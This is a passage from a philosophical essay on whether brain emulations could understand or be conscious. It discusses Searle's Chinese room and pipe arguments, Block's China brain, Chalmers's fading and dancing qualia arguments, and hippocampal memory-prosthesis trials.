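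Searle argued that the simulator copies the wrong thing about the brain. It reproduces the formal structure of neuron firings (which ones occur and in what order) but leaves out the causal properties that let neurons produce mental states. He concluded that formal structure is not enough for understanding, because the pipes have that structure and still understand nothing.

The pipes example is less convincing than the original room, where Searle can at least report that he doesn't understand Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, it rests instead on the intuition that waterworks don't understand things. Gottfried Leibniz relied on a similar intuition three centuries ago. He imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill, and said the visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing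 to explain a perception. But a visitor to an enlarged human brain would find nothing to explain a perception either. Kurzweil used this point against Searle, arguing that neurotransmitters are meaningless in themselves, so the same reasoning would show that people understand nothing.

Having a man operate the valves also makes the example look stronger than it is. If water arriving at one junction pushed open the next valve directly, much as one neuron acts on another, the machine would run by itself and resemble a brain more closely. But it would no longer contain a person who we know doesn't understand Chinese.

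The scale of the system makes the intuition even less reliable. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap assumed about 10^15 connections in a human brain. At one valve a second, the man would need about 32 million years to turn each valve once. People who picture the scene probably imagine a few dozen pipes and a few minutes' work. Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle's reasoning to that of someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light cannot be an electromagnetic wave. The magnet does make waves, but they oscillate far too slowly for anyone to see. These points show that finding it absurd for the pipes to understand Chinese is poor evidence against the idea, but they don't show that the idea is true.

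### The argument in premises

Searle later set out his reasoning as a short proof. The first three premises below come from his 1984 version, and the fourth from the original paper:

1. Programs are purely formal. Their rules respond to the shapes of symbols and ignore what the symbols stand for.
2. Minds have contents. A belief about hamburgers is about hamburgers.
3. Formal structure is not enough, by itself, for content.

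It follows that running a program is not enough, by itself, for a mind.

4. Brains cause minds.

Anything else that causes a mind must therefore have causal powers equal to the brain's, and it cannot get them merely by running a program.

Searle's critics disagreed about which step of his argument to reject. Paul Churchland, himself a critic, found this disagreement embarrassing when reviewing *The Rediscovery of the Mind* in the London Review of Books. When Searle asked why the philosopher Daniel Dennett would not say which of the three premises he rejected, Dennett answered that he had been publishing criticisms since 1980 and that Searle had stopped addressing them in 1982.

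Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, rejected the first premise, arguing that a running program isn't merely formal because it makes a machine do things. Chalmers made a similar point with a parody. Recipes are purely formal, formal structure is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe cannot be enough to make a cake. The parody shows that the text of a program is different from a machine running it. Searle could reply that the flour and butter make the cake crumbly, and that someone who followed the recipe with sand would get no cake. This defence of the first premise relies on the pipe example again. In his view a computer's hardware is incidental to the program, because the same program could run on pipes, which obviously lack the brain's special powers.

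The brain simulator reply challenges the third premise only for programs that simulate a working brain. According to this reply, the formal structure of a working brain may be enough for understanding, even if formal structure in general is not. According to the systems reply, discussed below, the Chinese room doesn't support the third premise at all.

The robot reply accepts the third premise and tries to add what is missing. It gives the computer a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbol for a hamburger has a causal connection with hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and that the man inside would not know they came from a camera. Jerry Fodor, in one of the 27 commentaries printed with the paper, agreed that running the brain's program is not enough. But he argued that if one kind of causal connection fails, the kind that passes through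 a little man in a robot's head, it doesn't follow that every kind would. An emulation of an adult also has a history that Schank's program lacked, since the person it copies learned the word "hamburger" by seeing and eating hamburgers. It is an open question whether the copied symbol would keep that meaning, but it wouldn't start out as an arbitrary shape.

Few people deny the fourth premise, that brains cause minds, but it leaves open which of the brain's powers matter. Brains also give off heat and use sugar, and a thinking machine could presumably do without both. If the pattern of causes and effects among the neurons is what matters, an accurate emulation would have it, and Searle's final conclusion would be no objection to emulation.

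### The systems reply

According to the systems reply, the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rule book, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Dennett defended the idea in The New York Review of Books by arguing that it would be a mistake to conclude that a person doesn't enjoy a pizza because no part of the person enjoys it.

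Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. If someone insists that a "Chinese subsystem" in his head does, Searle's response was that this subsystem knows only which squiggle follows which, whereas the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. He also thought the systems reply would make minds too common. A stomach processes information under some description, so if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, the stomach would understand too.

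The memorising argument assumes that if a system is inside a man, he must understand whatever it understands. The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block denied this, and compared the case to multiple personality, with two people in one head. Cole suggested asking the room more personal questions, such as how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers would express someone else's memories and opinions, not Searle's. This fits an emulation especially well, because if the man at the valves were running a copy of a particular woman's brain, the answers would describe her childhood, about which he knows nothing. If anyone understood the questions, it would be her, so his ignorance would not show that nobody understood them.

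Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, also expected two minds in the room. The man's brain supports one causal organisation and the marks on paper support another, much as one computer can run two programs. Penrose found it very implausible that a man carrying out rules could produce a separate "disembodied" understanding that did not affect his own consciousness. The idea is strange, but its strangeness does not prove that no program could be enough for understanding, which is what Searle claimed to have shown. The systems reply establishes at most that something in the room might understand Chinese even though the man does not.

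Searle's worry about stomachs is easier to answer for an emulation than for Schank's program. An emulation has a Chinese speaker's behaviour and something like the organisation of her brain, while a stomach has neither. A person can therefore credit the emulation with understanding without having to credit every organ that has inputs and outputs.

### A nation acting as neurons

Two years before Searle's paper, Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* proposed a brain made of people. Every citizen of China receives a list of phone numbers. When a citizen's phone rings, he or she calls everyone on the list, and they then call everyone on theirs. Nobody needs to say anything, because only the pattern of calls matters. The lists make the calls follow the same pattern as the firing of neurons in a person who is in pain. Would the nation then be in pain, even if none of its citizens was?

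China has about 1.4 billion people and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so each citizen would have to stand in for roughly 60 neurons. If the brain's 10^15 connections were divided among them, each would have a list of about 700,000 numbers to call. But the argument doesn't depend on the size of China's population. If a mental state is defined entirely by its causes and effects, and the calls reproduce the causes and effects of pain, then the nation has pain. Block thought this result counted against functionalism.

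In 1961, Anatoly Mickevich published a short story with a similar plot. In it, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours passing binary numbers to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. One character concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. Yet none of the students knew Portuguese, which is some evidence that a group can do things that none of its members can. It isn't evidence either way about whether the group understood the sentence.

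Cole reversed Block's example by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious. The neurons would know that they were absorbing chemicals and passing on signals, but might wrongly think it absurd that together they produced somebody who understood English. The example shows that the parts of a system can misjudge the whole, but it doesn't show that a nation could feel anything.

Block's example concerns feeling, whereas Searle's concerns understanding, and it is reasonable to treat them differently. Block was among the first to make the systems reply to Searle, although he doubted that the nation would feel pain. Someone might hold that the nation, wired like a Chinese speaker's brain, would understand a question about hamburgers without ever feeling hungry. In 2010, Searle extended his conclusion from intentionality to consciousness as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy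 entry points out that the original argument does not directly support this change. Terry Horgan defended the link in 2013, arguing that the real lesson of the Chinese room is that genuine intentionality requires felt inner states. If Horgan is right, any reason to doubt that an emulation feels anything is also a reason to doubt that it understands anything.

### Simulated storms and simulated sums

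In his paper, Searle argued that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood, so there is no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. He added that a simulation of lactation produces no milk and a simulation of photosynthesis produces no sugar.

But simulating some processes does seem to produce the real thing. If a program simulates an accountant adding a column of figures, the total is a real total, and a client can use it to pay a bill. Similarly, in 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a set of written instructions that would let somebody who had never heard of chess produce good moves. Those moves could beat an opponent whether or not the operator understood the game. Addition, unlike rain, does not depend on a particular material. The storm comparison helps Searle only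 if understanding is more like rain than like addition, and he and his critics disagreed about that.

Searle's position on addition shifted. In 1980 he credited his desk adding machine with "calculating capacities", which suggests that the calculating was real. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 1990), he argued that nothing in a computer's circuits corresponds directly to multiplying six by eight. The circuits go through electrical states, and users interpret some of them as numbers. On this view a machine's calculation is only "as-if" calculation, a phrase the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* uses to describe weak AI. This answer preserves the storm comparison but makes it less interesting. If as-if arithmetic gets every tax return right, as-if understanding might also do everything that anyone wanted from real understanding.

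Searle anticipated the reply that minds, unlike storms, consist of information processing. He thought this reply used "information processing" ambiguously. If the term means what people do when they think about a sum, it already involves understanding, and nobody has shown that computers do it. If it only means turning inputs into outputs that an observer could treat as information, computers do it, but so do stomachs and hurricanes. A defender of emulation needs a definition between these two. An emulation reproduces the organisation that a brain has and a hurricane lacks, and one can describe that organisation without mentioning meaning or an observer.

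### Could a wall run a word processor?

Searle later questioned whether there is any fact about which program a physical system is running. By 1990 he was claiming that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time. A wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the program's formal structure. A big enough wall would also be running any program in anyone's brain, so it would have a mind if running the right program were enough for one.

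Chalmers replied in two papers. In *On implementing a computation* (1994), he proposed that a physical system implements a computation only if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. In a 1996 paper, he tested this idea against the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that every ordinary physical object, such as a rock, implements every computation of a simple kind.

A network of two neurons, A and B, is enough to show how the dispute works. Each neuron fires at the next step if the other is firing now, and otherwise stays silent. Writing 1 for firing and 0 for silent, there are four possible states:

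| A and B now | A and B at the next step | Happens if only A fires at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Yes |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Yes |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | No |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | No |

If only A fires at the start, the two neurons alternate forever. The molecules in a wall never return to exactly the same arrangement, so an observer watching the wall for a few seconds can match the network's behaviour perfectly by labelling the arrangements during the first second "A fires", those during the next second "B fires", and so on.

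Chalmers objected that the wall would have to behave correctly in situations that didn't arise, as well as match the one run that did. If an experimenter makes both neurons fire, both will keep firing, as in the last row of the table. The wall has no arrangement labelled "both fire". Even if the observer picked one, nothing would keep the wall in arrangements with that label. The transitions that did match were also luck, because if a passing lorry had shaken the wall, its molecules would have ended up in arrangements with no label.

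Chalmers himself showed that this isn't quite enough to save the idea of implementation. Suppose we have a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever somebody sets it. When the dial is at 1, we label the odd ticks "A fires" and the even ticks "B fires". At 2, we label every tick "neither fires", and at 3, "both fire". The clock and dial now satisfy all four rows of the table, including the two that never happen in the run. If the dial had been at 3, for example, the system would have been in the "both fire" state and stayed there. By this standard, the clock and dial would be running the two-neuron network.

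Chalmers therefore required A and B to correspond to separate regions of the physical system, each affecting the other as the rule specifies. The clock and dial fail this test. A is firing when the dial is at 1 and the tick is odd, or when the dial is at 3. B is firing when the dial is at 1 and the tick is even, or when the dial is at 3. Both depend on the same clock and dial, so neither has a region of its own. The real network passes, as would two water tanks connected so that each fills if the other was full and otherwise empties.

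The requirement becomes much harder to meet as the network grows. If each neuron either fires or stays silent, two neurons have four possible states and 86 billion have 2 to the power of 86 billion. A system that implements the network has to make the right transition from every one of these states. Chalmers found that a fake implementation could still satisfy his definition if every part of it kept a record of every other part. With three parts, the record would triple in size at each step and reach about 5 × 10^47 times its original size after 100 steps, so a wall would not keep such a record by accident.

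Chalmers also admitted that his rule about separate regions may be too strict. Computers often move data from one part of memory to another, so a simulated neuron may have no fixed location in the machine. He suggested treating such a machine as implementing a more complicated computation that is related to the simpler one in a purely mathematical way. Emulations on ordinary computers would need some such allowance.

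Searle had already conceded that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. His deeper complaint was that something is a computer only relative to somebody who treats it as one. An object in nature might have the shape of a chair, but it would not function as a chair until somebody used or regarded it as one. He summarised his two arguments in The New York Review of Books: the Chinese room shows that "semantics is not intrinsic to syntax", and the newer argument shows that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". Chalmers agreed that people choose which of a system's many computations to describe, but thought that each description is still objectively true or false. Whether one tank fills after the other was full doesn't depend on anybody's point of view. Searle accepted that such patterns exist in nature, and denied only that they are computations without an interpreter.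 If an emulation has a mind because of its causal pattern, it matters little whether the pattern is called a "computation".

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argued that over a limited period every open physical system implements the trace of a single program run, meaning the sequence of states the program actually goes through. Suppose the two neurons never fire together during a run, and someone removes the mechanism that would have kept both firing if they had. Everything that happens in the network stays the same, so it is hard to see how an experience could disappear. Chalmers mentioned a similar argument by Tim Maudlin but left it for another occasion. The difficulty seems more serious for feeling than for understanding. Someone who could answer only the one question that came up, and would have answered any other with nonsense, did not understand it. It is much less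 clear whether a person would stop feeling pain because an unused connection had been removed.

Shagrir also objected that one physical system could satisfy the definitions for several complex computations at once. If the right computation is enough for a mind, the system might then have several minds. Chalmers accepts this for a computer running two programs, but it is harder to accept if the computations come from different ways of describing a single process.

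These disputes weaken Searle's wall argument more than his water-pipe argument. Chalmers's definition excludes the wall because it lacks the right causal structure, but a complete hydraulic copy of a brain would have that structure, with a separate connection for every synapse. Anyone who accepts the definition and believes that the right computation is enough for a mind must accept that the pipes could understand Chinese.

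### What Searle allows

Searle thought that a man-made machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours would obviously think, because anyone who exactly duplicates the causes could duplicate the effects. He considered whether a different chemistry would also work a question for research, like whether photosynthesis is possible without chlorophyll. He also agreed that digital computers can think, if the term covers anything that can be described as running a program, since people fit that description and people think. But he didn't believe that people think because they run programs.

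Whether Searle would expect the copy to understand Chinese therefore depends on how engineers build it. He would expect understanding if they made artificial neurons with the relevant powers of real ones and connected them like a Chinese speaker's, but not if they ran a numerical model of the same neurons on a computer. He said the relevant powers depend on the brain's biochemistry or something equivalent, but he gave no test for telling which powers those are. Current biological theories of consciousness try to be more specific. Until somebody identifies the powers, an engineer who accepts Searle's position cannot tell whether a particular artificial neuron is good enough.

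Searle also considered a robot with a brain-shaped computer in its head that simulated every synapse and behaved exactly like a person. He agreed that people would find it rational, even irresistible, to credit the robot with a mind, but only until they learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. With an emulation, people would know about the program from the start, but they would also know that it was copied from a thinking brain, which Searle's original examples gave them no reason to believe.

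### What the argument leaves untouched

Searle's argument does not limit what an emulation could do. In the Chinese room, he assumes from the start that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. In 1990 he added that computers could obviously simulate the brain's operations, in the same sense that they can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. He was therefore more optimistic about emulation than Penrose or Landgrebe and Smith. If he was right, an emulated accountant could do the accounts and learn the new tax rules, and so be strong AI in the ability sense, without understanding anything.

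In 2001, the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese room as useless because a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker was still science fiction. Large language models have since made fluent conversation with a machine common. They don't refute Searle, who assumed this ability from the start, but they have made it harder to say what understanding, in his sense, would add. ChatGPT's answers for the 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the Chinese room included a claim to understand English words, followed by agreement that Searle's argument applied to it. Neither statement is good evidence, because the model was trained on human writing that contains both opinions. A brain emulation's claim to understand would instead come from a copy of the processes that lead a person to make the same claim. Searle would still reject it, because a simulation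 built from water pipes would produce the same claim.

The material affects ability only through speed. Dennett argued that a system too slow to cope with its surroundings is not intelligent in any practical sense, which would rule out a man operating 10^15 valves. Maudlin replied that extreme slowness does not prevent a system from thinking or being conscious. They may both be right, since Dennett was concerned with what a system can do quickly enough and Maudlin with whether it has a mind. A fast computer running the same network would not have this problem, and Searle gave no reason to expect it to do worse at any task than the speaker whose brain it simulated.

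## A brain whose neurons are replaced one by one

Suppose surgeons replace a living person's neurons with chips, a few at a time, and each chip sends the signals its neuron would have sent. The person keeps talking and working as usual, because their muscles receive the same commands. Given this assumption, the finished machine has a person's general intelligence. Anyone who thinks it has no mind must explain what happened to the person's mind during the operation.

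### From Pylyshyn to Searle

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn posed this problem in 1980, in a commentary published with Searle's Chinese room paper. He predicted that a person whose brain cells were replaced with matching chips would "just keep right on speaking" (quoted in Cao 2022, *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*). If Searle was right, Pylyshyn suggested, the words would at some point stop meaning anything to the speaker, though nobody could tell when.

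In his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagines a robot surgeon that simulates a thin layer of a patient's brain on a computer while the patient is awake. The patient can press a button to switch between the living layer and the simulation. Once the patient is satisfied that the two feel the same, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer, until the computer is simulating the whole brain.

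Searle considered chip replacement in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) and described three possible outcomes. The patient's mental life might continue unchanged. It might shrink to nothing while the patient's behaviour stayed normal. Or the patient might remain fully conscious but gradually become paralysed. Searle thought all three were conceivable, and took this to show that behaviour and experience are different things.

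### What Chalmers set out to show

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argued that only the first outcome is plausible if the chips function as the neurons did. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. He defended a principle of organizational invariance, according to which any system with the same functional organization as a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences, provided the two match in enough detail to fix everything they are disposed to do. Chalmers thought that matching them neuron by neuron would probably be enough.

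The principle would be false if an isomorph could lack experience entirely (absent qualia) or have different experiences from the original (inverted qualia), such as seeing blue where the original sees red. Block's nation and Searle's water pipes are supposed examples of absent qualia.

Chalmers argued that the laws of nature in the actual world rule out an isomorph without experience, not that the idea is a contradiction in terms. He offered his two thought experiments as arguments from plausibility, not as proofs.

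### Fading qualia

The fading argument is meant to rule out absent qualia:

1. Suppose that a silicon isomorph of a conscious person has no experience.
2. Between the person and the isomorph lies a series of brains, each with slightly more silicon than the last. All of them have the same organization, so they all behave and judge alike.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience either vanishes suddenly or fades gradually.
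4. If it vanishes suddenly, swapping one neuron, or even a few molecules, switches off a whole field of experience. No known law of nature has a break of this kind.
5. If it fades, some brain in the middle has faint experiences but judges them to be vivid. A rational, attentive being would then be wrong about nearly everything it felt.
6. Both results are very implausible, so the silicon isomorph is probably conscious.

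Chalmers imagines a being partway through the replacement, whom he calls Joe, at a basketball game. Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms while seeing only pale pink and murky brown, and complains of a throbbing headache when he feels only a mild twinge. People's experiences also fade when they fall asleep, but their abilities fade too, whereas Joe can still tell every shade of red from every other.

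Chalmers accepts that consciousness can come in degrees. He objects to the middle cases because of the mistakes Joe would have to make in them. His argument therefore differs from the familiar one that a heap of sand remains a heap no matter how many grains are removed.

The argument doesn't rule out inverted qualia. If the silicon brain saw blue where the original saw red, the partly replaced brains might see purples, and each could be right about how vivid its experiences were and how they differed from one another.

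### Dancing qualia

Chalmers's other argument covers inverted qualia as well:

1. Suppose that a person sees red and the silicon isomorph, looking at the same apple, sees blue.
2. Compare brains that are 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% silicon. Nobody can get from red to blue in ten unnoticeable jumps, so at least one neighbouring pair must have noticeably different experiences.
3. Take one brain from that pair and install the other's version of the differing tenth as a backup circuit, with a switch between the two.
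4. Flipping the switch changes the experience. If it is flipped back and forth, the colours "dance".
5. The organization is the same in both positions, so the person does not notice, remark on or even pause at the change.
6. It is extremely implausible that a rational person who was paying full attention could miss this, so isomorphs probably have the same experiences.

The switch argument works equally well against absent qualia, in which case experience would jump between vivid and faint. Chalmers considered it more powerful than the argument about Joe, whose mistake builds up over many operations, because the switch makes a large change in an instant while the subject is paying attention.

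Chalmers kept the swapped portion small because replacing half a brain at once might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. The argument therefore doesn't rule out very slight inversions, since two dark reds might be so close that each of ten equal steps between them would be too small to see. It also doesn't rule out that experience depends on a system's speed or distant past, or that colours invert only at the unattended edge of vision. He found all of these possible but arbitrary.

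### Could anyone be so wrong about their own experience?

Some people are badly wrong about what they experience. Patients with blindness denial insist that they can see when they probably have no visual experience. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's is not. His premise is only that a rational being whose thinking is unimpaired cannot be so mistaken.

An opponent can object that all the evidence for that premise comes from brains made entirely of neurons. The chips guarantee that Joe would praise the uniforms whatever he felt, so his praise is not evidence that he sees them vividly. Someone who thinks experience depends on biology would expect introspection to go wrong in a half-silicon brain, even if its reasoning stayed intact.

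This reply makes it hard to explain why human judgements about experience are accurate at all, or why anybody should trust them. If Joe can judge that he sees bright red without seeing it, then the judgement doesn't require the experience, and an ordinary brain produces the same judgement from the same pattern of signals. Chalmers adds that molecules in living brains constantly change in ways that don't affect what the neurons do. If such details mattered to experience, everyone's experience of colour might be changing now without their noticing.

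In *Let's Dance!*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima argue that the dancing argument equivocates between a change in experience and an experience of change. The two do differ, because a person can notice that the apple has turned blue only by comparing it with a memory of how it looked before. If the new circuit also supplies the remembered colour, the person will see blue and remember blue, so it is less strange that they miss the change. But the circuit is only a tenth of the brain, and the memory may be stored elsewhere. In that case the person would see blue, remember red and judge that the two match, which is as implausible as Chalmers says.

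Performing the experiment would not help. Chalmers admits that he already knows he would report seeing a constant red, and someone who believes that the colours dance unnoticed predicts the same report. The result therefore should not leave Chalmers even more convinced, as he thinks it would.

### Searle's trapped patient

In Searle's version, the patient's experience shrinks and the patient knows it. When doctors hold up a red object, the patient wants to cry out that everything has gone dark, but hears their own voice calmly report a red object. The patient's beliefs are true but no longer control the body.

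Chalmers objects that nothing in the patient's brain could support these new beliefs. The remaining neurons behave just as they would have without the replacement, when they would have helped to support thoughts about the basketball game. Searle cannot attribute the horror to the chips, since he doubts that they support any thoughts. Unless beliefs can change independently of everything that happens in the brain, the patient cannot acquire the thought "I'm going blind" without some change in the signals.

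This is a good reply to the case of the trapped patient, but it doesn't answer the broader claim that experience could shrink. Searle could drop the inner cry and say that the patient's experience disappears while the patient goes on sincerely believing that nothing has changed. This patient would be the same case as Joe, so the disagreement would again be about whether Joe is possible.

The paralysis outcome does not conflict with the principle, because if the patient loses control of the body, the chips have failed to reproduce the brain's organization. Paralysis is the only one of Searle's three outcomes that the surgeons could see from outside, and some critics of the thought experiment expect roughly this kind of failure.

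### Can a chip do everything a neuron does?

Cao questions whether anything except living tissue could have the brain's organization, but does not dispute the principle of invariance. Neurons also communicate by means other than spikes. Some release nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through membranes to nearby cells. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. Astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal brain cell, help regulate synapses. A chip that matched a neuron's spikes but lacked these other interactions would alter the behaviour of the cells around it.

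The chip would also need to match what happens inside the neuron. Cao counts a neuron's internal changes as part of its output because they affect how it responds later. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith points out that neurons change through their normal activity and do not respond to the same stimulus in the same way twice. Some of that variation is noise, which a chip need not copy exactly. But the chip would need to copy lasting changes in the neuron's sensitivity, or its responses would increasingly differ from the original's over the following days.

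Temperature is another complication because it affects how quickly ion channels open and close. Neurons also influence their neighbours through electric fields. *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, a forum post, cites these fields as a reason to doubt that artificial neurons could be equivalent to real ones, and argues that matching a neuron's speed would be even harder. The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives the example of neurons that seem to fire partly to clear metabolic waste. A chip has no such waste, so a perfect substitute might need its own metabolism.

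Cao compares the problem to building a green brain. The brain's colour plays no part in thinking, but probably no set of green materials has all the properties a working brain needs. Silicon may also lack some of these properties, even if nothing about minds requires carbon.

Chalmers answers part of this. His first chip needs devices to convert chemical signals into digital ones and back, but once two neighbouring neurons are both silicon, a digital link can replace the chemistry between them. If other brain cells matter, the surgeons replace those too. By the end, no component has to release nitric oxide, provided that the chips calculate the effects the gas would have had. That calculation may be very large. On Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, once corrected, tracking small molecules takes a million times as much processing as tracking spikes and synapses alone.

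Chalmers says that if silicon cannot do a neuron's job at all, then no silicon isomorph exists and the principle is unaffected. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle is compatible with a world in which only neurons, glia (the brain's other cells) and similar materials can support consciousness. The principle then survives, but it is useless to anyone who wants to build an emulation. The fading argument is also weaker, because if the laws of nature rule out a working half-silicon brain, Joe could never exist, and a critic need not worry about how wrong Joe would be about his own experience.

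The principle therefore helps emulation only if the brain has the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom hoped for. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about copying narrow abilities under restricted conditions, because those abilities depend on far fewer of the brain's properties. Her doubts are about copying the whole range of mental states in ordinary life.

### From chips in a skull to software

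A brain full of chips still has a separate part for every neuron, each acting directly on the next. An emulation on an ordinary computer stores its neurons as numbers, which a processor reads and rewrites in turn. Chalmers tries to extend the fading argument to such a system by replacing the neurons with tiny people. They gradually "double up" on their tasks and keep written records of each part's state. If the number of workers halved in every round, 37 rounds would reduce 86 billion to one, who would be in much the same position as the man in the Chinese room. Chalmers thinks the system of records would have the experiences, if its causal organization survives.

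The main difficulty is whether the brain's causal organization survives these changes. In the skull, one chip makes the next one fire. In the final room, a single worker reads one mark on paper and writes another, so every causal step goes through that worker. Chalmers's account of what it takes to implement a computation allows such an arrangement, but integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical causes and effects, does not treat the two systems as equivalent. Behaviour stays the same as fewer workers take over more of the jobs, so it cannot show which view is right.

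Speed is a further problem. A single processor updating 86 billion neurons a thousand times a second would have about 12 millionths of a billionth of a second for each update, during which light travels less than a hundredth of a millimetre. A real emulation would therefore use many processors or run slowly. Chalmers concedes that surgeons could not switch a circuit between systems running at very different speeds, but suggests slowing the faster one down first. He thinks it would be odd if a difference in speed alone changed an experience of red to one of blue.

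An emulation made from a scan also has a different history from a brain that surgeons converted gradually, but the fading argument compares a series of possible systems and does not require that each one developed from the one before. If the last system in the series is conscious, a newly built machine with the same organization should be too, unless experience depends on past events that left no trace in the machine.

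Chalmers accepts that his conclusion also applies to Searle's water pipes and Block's nation. A critic can reverse the argument: if the pipes certainly feel nothing, then there must be a being like Joe somewhere between the brain and the pipes. This reply relies on an intuition about the pipes, while Chalmers relies on the assumption that rational people know roughly what they are feeling. His assumption seems better supported, at least for people, but neither has been tested on anything like a half-converted brain.

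### Replacement in practice: the hippocampal implant

The closest real experiments involve the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that people need to form new memories. After surgeons removed the hippocampus of a patient known as H.M. in the 1950s, he could recall the distant past but could not retain anything new. A team at Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center and the University of Southern California has tried to assist the hippocampus using a mathematical model of its function.

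Wake Forest Baptist's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) describes the first human trial. Eight epilepsy patients already had electrodes in their brains to help doctors locate the source of their seizures. Each patient saw an image and, after a short delay, had to pick it out from four or five. The researchers recorded neurons in the hippocampus during correct answers and used the recordings to fit a model for each patient. The model predicts the firing of the region CA1 from the firing of CA3, which feeds into it. During later trials, the researchers stimulated the patient's hippocampus with the model's patterns. Performance rose by 37% over baseline with simple images, and by 35% in a harder test with photographs that patients had seen up to 75 minutes earlier. These gains are relative, so a patient who had answered 50% correctly would reach about 68%.

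A model that turns CA3's signals into CA1's is a rough version of Pylyshyn's chip, since it copies what a piece of tissue does with its input. But the researchers left the tissue in place and connected. Robert Hampson, who led the study, described the stimulation as a boost to the patient's own memory, not a replacement.

*Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger study of 25 people from the same pool of patients. Some received patterns from the original model, some patterns linked to the type of image on the screen, and a few both. Among patients with impaired memory, correct recognition was 75.5% for images shown with stimulation and 61.9% for images shown without it. For those with normal memory, the figures were 83.0% and 76.1%. Random or mismatched patterns reduced the impaired group's score to 56.4%, so the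 benefit did not come from electricity alone. However, the analysis omitted pictures of buildings because stimulation based on image type always worsened performance on them, so the reported gains are somewhat inflated.

Fixed stimulation patterns for particular kinds of image were less successful. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) derived separate patterns for animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles in 14 patients, 12 of whom also appear in the 2022 study. Overall, three patients improved significantly and four got worse. Across 67 combinations of patient and image type, performance rose significantly in nine and fell in five. Five of the six patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain improved on at least one type of image. Each combination included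 so few trials that the study had only about a 10% chance of detecting a real effect, and patterns meant for a different type of image sometimes helped too. The stimulation evidently affects memory, but researchers cannot yet reliably control its effect.

Recent reviews are cautious. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* treats the eight-patient result as a proof of concept that researchers have yet to extend to larger groups and other tasks, and *Advances in neuroprostheses* calls current memory implants "still largely exploratory". According to Freethink's *Brain-zapping tech improves memory by more than 50%*, the electrodes in one study could reach only 40 to 100 neurons. Even 100 is about one in 860 million of the brain's neurons. A practical device would need longer-lasting electrodes that can stimulate hundreds or thousands of neurons.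 Current electrodes eventually fail as scar tissue forms around them, and in these trials doctors removed them after monitoring the patients' seizures.

Dong Song, one of the project's leaders, now wants to find out whether a firing pattern can create a memory by itself. Ballon (2026) reports in *From Alzheimer's to PTSD* that Song proposes to use AI to match brain activity to events in a person's daily life, write in the pattern for an event that never happened, and ask whether the person remembers it. If the person said yes, that would show that the pattern is enough to make someone report a memory. It would not settle the dispute between Chalmers and Searle, because both can accept that the right signals make a patient say "I remember".

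### Would the patient survive?

A person considering the full operation might care less about whether the resulting machine has experiences than about whose they are. Academic philosophers answered a question about this in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which described mind uploading as replacing a brain with a digital emulation and offered "survival" and "death" as answers. Of the roughly 1,000 who answered, 27.5% accepted or leaned towards survival and 54.2% towards death, while 18.4% gave some other answer. Only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, so these figures may not represent the profession.

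A philosopher can answer "death" and still think that the copy has a mind. In the same survey, 40.1% said that a person would die in a teletransporter that rebuilt the body from new matter, and 35.2% said that the person would survive. The traveller who stepped out would be an ordinary human being, and presumably conscious, so many of those who answered "death" must have thought that this would be a different person. A philosopher could likewise think that an emulation is fully conscious but is a different person from the original.

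Another question, about which groups have at least some conscious members, was closer to the issue of whether machines can have minds. Among respondents, 39.2% accepted or leaned towards including future AI systems, and 26.8% rejected or leaned against including them. The question covered future AI of every kind, and the survey had no separate question about whether a brain emulation would be conscious.

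## An exact simulation on an ordinary computer: intelligent but not conscious?

An emulation that ran on conventional chips and behaved exactly as its original would be strong AI in the ability sense, because it could do everything the original could. If its simulated hand touched a hot simulated stove, it would shout, and the next day it would describe the pain. Several prominent consciousness researchers could accept all of this and still deny that the emulation felt any pain.

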